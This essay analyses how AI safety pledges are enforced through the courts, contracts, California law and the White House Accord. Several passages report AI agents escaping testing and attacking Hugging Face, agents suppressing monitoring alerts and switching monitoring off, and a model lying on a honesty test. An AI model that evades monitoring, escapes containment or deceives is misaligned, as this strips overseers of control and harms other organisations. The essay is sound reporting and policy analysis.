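Michael insisted that nothing had changed. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes him as writing that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk". He had a point, because Lin had no authority over the designation under the 2018 act, which the Washington judges had refused to suspend in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department gets AI during a war.

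In September the same court upheld that designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case depended on the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but based its decision on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

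Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" must mean something deceptive or hostile because it is listed beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

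#### Did the government punish the refusal or the publicity?

The two courts disagreed about what had provoked the government. Lin pointed to Anthropic's speech, citing Michael's complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and Hegseth's reference to its "arrogance". She added that the government kept seeking Anthropic's help, which it would be unlikely to do with a real saboteur. The appeals court found that the department had objected to Anthropic's refusal rather than its speech, since it had tolerated years of the company's advocacy and kept negotiating after Amodei published his views.

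This disagreement matters to any company that has promised to restrict the use of its AI. If Lin is right, Anthropic could have declined quietly and lost little more than the contract. If the appeals court is right, the refusal alone was enough to bring on more than a cancelled contract. Both may be partly right, because the refusal explains why the department wanted another supplier, and the public quarrel may explain why Hegseth went so much further than cancelling the agreement. Lin accepted that Hegseth was free to choose any AI company.

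The majority's reading also affects how a company can keep such a promise. Anthropic could put an exclusion in the contract, where the customer can ignore it, or train the model to refuse. Training is more reliable, but Katsas counted it as manipulation. Anthropic had shown Lin that the two exclusions were purely contractual and that it could not change a model once the department had it. Neither fact protected the company under the 2018 act, because Anthropic trains other restrictions into Claude and might have trained in more.

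#### What the refusal cost and what it changed

Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The majority was sceptical, noting that the company's reported value had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. After both rulings, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it can't enforce Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which Lin struck down.

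The government found it hard to do without the company. The military was still using Claude in late March, mainly through Palantir's targeting system, Maven, according to the Washington Examiner. In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

The refusal did little to stop the military from getting AI without Anthropic's exclusions. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. By May the department had agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in every such contract, so these companies presumably accepted it. Karnofsky predicted that a unilateral pause would have similarly little effect. But Anthropic kept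 its promise at a visible loss, which is some evidence that the promise constrained it.

### When a safety assurance becomes a consumer claim

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes this as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on a law that allows the state to act against a public nuisance and on the Unfair Competition Law, which the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) summarises as prohibiting "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices.

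OpenAI had assured users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure, isolated environments. Bonta alleges that it deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it began. Bonta argues that if all this is true, the assurances deceived OpenAI's customers and everybody else.

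A deception claim needs no contract because it rests on what a business told the public. It therefore gives legal weight to documents that seemed to commit the company to nothing when it published them. Such a claim fits statements about present conduct better than promises about the future. A court can ask whether "We test our models in secure environments" was accurate when OpenAI said it. But a company that says "We will stop development at critical capability" and later changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause and explained why, which would make such a claim much harder to bring against it.

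The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested Bonta's allegations. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Other laboratories have reported similar escapes, which is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but not to the charge that it described its testing as safer than it was.

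The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. On 16 September the company published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Bonta says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but would not give details of all the incidents. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The figure is hard to interpret without those details, since a loss of control could be anything from a brief lapse to an attack on another company.

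Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's publications. In October the company disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Suits like this could discourage honest disclosures as well as misleading assurances, because lawyers can use either against a company. A cautious company might respond by promising and reporting less. Bonta's complaint about redacted answers is partly an attempt to discourage silence too.

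Bonta wants the court to fine OpenAI, make it give up profits from the practices he describes, and order it to develop and test its models safely. An order about testing would apply to training and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began.

### The memorandum after one year

Bonta's office already had a signed agreement with OpenAI, the October 2025 memorandum. It protected the safety committee's power to halt releases and required OpenAI to give the committee proper staff and resources, and to appoint a second nonprofit-only director within a year.

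OpenAI met the deadline for appointing the director about six weeks early. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website by critics of the arrangement, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist, on 9 September. He and Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, are now the only two of its eleven directors who don't serve on both boards. Two bankers who joined in July serve on both. The critics conclude that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent, and they suspect that the uproar over Hugging Face prompted the appointment. They may be right, but the deadline alone was reason enough to appoint somebody, and the uproar may have had more effect on the choice of a safety specialist.

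The dispute over staffing is harder to settle. The critics point out that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack, and they doubt that a few part-time directors can oversee so much work. But the memorandum requires resources for the committee, and the closure of teams elsewhere in the company is only indirect evidence of what the committee has. Whether the committee has proper resources is also a matter of judgement, whereas "one director within a year" is easy to check. OpenAI met the director requirement with weeks to spare, as one would expect if the form of a pledge determines how well its maker keeps it.

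Bonta did not list a breach of the memorandum among his grounds for suing in November, most likely because its best-known terms are about who governs OpenAI, while his complaint is about how it tested models and what it said about the tests. Consumer law gave him the stronger claim, but the memorandum may have helped him indirectly by giving his office a continuing role in OpenAI's affairs.

### Published policies with a fine attached

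SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law leaves the framework's contents largely to the companies, Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul pledges.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project says this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged many pages later that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

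OpenAI defended itself by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves over long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure this ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company would not know when the safeguards were required, because it can't test for that ability. No independent party could rule on the question before the launch, and the model went on sale.

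Google and xAI produced similar disputes in the year before March 2026:

| Company | What its framework required | What happened | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | New evaluations after a "material increase in performance" | In February 2026 an updated "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% | The tests of the older model applied; later, that it had also run additional ones |
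| xAI | No deployment of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | A week after publishing the rule in August 2025, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% | The rule did not apply to a model designed for coding |

xAI's rule had everything that a specific pledge should have, including a named test and a number, and it lasted a week. The company escaped through the scope of the rule instead of its wording. It later released another model that scored 49%. That might mean the threshold had begun to influence training, or that the company had learned to meet the test.

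#### The size of the fine

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares this with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. If a new model added only 5% to that revenue, delaying its launch by about nine hours would cost as much as the largest fine for one violation.

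The expected penalty is even smaller, because a breach is hard to prove when the wording is ambiguous. But a finding that a company broke its own safety policy could cost it far more than the fine, since other plaintiffs could use the finding as evidence and customers might leave. California's suit against OpenAI would be much easier to win if a court had already made such a finding.

The law also changed what companies write. A penalty that applies only to what a company chooses to write down will tend to make it write less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. Its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. OpenAI published its own narrower framework in May, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Nothing on record shows that the dispute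 led to the new framework, but OpenAI had just argued over the meaning of one policy and had reason to prefer a shorter one.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes, regards the law's open wording as a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to fix the right safeguards. Gallagher partly agrees but would copy financial accounting, where in the United States a body of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees that body. An AI company would still be judged against technical standards, but it could not make them easier by rewriting its own policy.

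### The White House Accord

The Accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 has no penalties, no agency to supervise compliance and no certification, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. SB 53, by contrast, provides for a fine. The Accord calls for an independent external auditor but does not specify what the auditor must test or who should do the work. Unlike most earlier pledges, it covers training as well as release. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories' promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

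The milestones of 3 December cover internal controls as well as the auditor and the internal team due by 31 December. According to CNA, the companies agreed to announce by 31 December how they would put the controls into practice, and to have minimum standards for them by 31 January 2027, the target date for the board review.

The dates don't guarantee quality. Each company sets its own minimum standards, and none of the published milestones requires it to release the auditor's findings. OpenAI has already linked its limited November agreements with outside evaluators to the Accord.

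The government can make a breach unpleasant for a company whatever the text of the agreement says. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its four leaders include Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, according to Crowell & Moring. Ten days later the commission served investigative demands on OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A signatory that missed its deadline would disappoint officials who can investigate it or stop buying from it. Officials could also use this influence against safety, as Hegseth did when he wanted Anthropic's exclusions removed.

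Keeping the Accord may also be legally risky. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise concerns under antitrust law, which bars competitors from coordinating in ways that harm buyers. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to "pace" development. Most promises to hold back are easier to keep if competitors make them too, but joint promises are also the most likely to look like a cartel.

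### Who can act, and what has changed a release

| Route | Who can act | What it costs the company | Effect on a release by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | The customer, by leaving or by excluding the supplier | Anthropic: a contract worth up to $200 million and its defence business, for keeping its exclusions | None on Anthropic's models; the department began removing Claude |
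| Unfair Competition Law | State attorney general | Fines, lost profits and a court order, if California wins | None known |
| Memorandum with California | State attorney general | Possible court action; OpenAI can't leave without the state's consent | The safety committee has delayed models, but not demonstrably because of the memorandum |
| SB 53 | The state | Up to $1 million for each violation | None known; OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex despite the objection |
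| White House Accord | Nobody formally | Bad publicity and the displeasure of officials | None known |

In the two clearest cases of a government changing a release in 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market, and officials restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 by asking, soon after they had shown what they could do to Anthropic. Neither case depended on a penalty for breaking a pledge, and a government that can already stop a model has little need to sue over a broken promise.

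State governments have no export controls, so they need companies' promises more than the federal government does. Of their options, Bonta's suit could do the most to change how a company develops its models, because a judge can order new testing practices, while a company can pay a fine and change nothing. But the suit may be slow. Anthropic's case took almost six months to reach a final judgment in the district court even though most of the facts were undisputed, and OpenAI disputes much more. By the time a court decides whether OpenAI's 2026 assurances were misleading, the company will probably have replaced the models they described.
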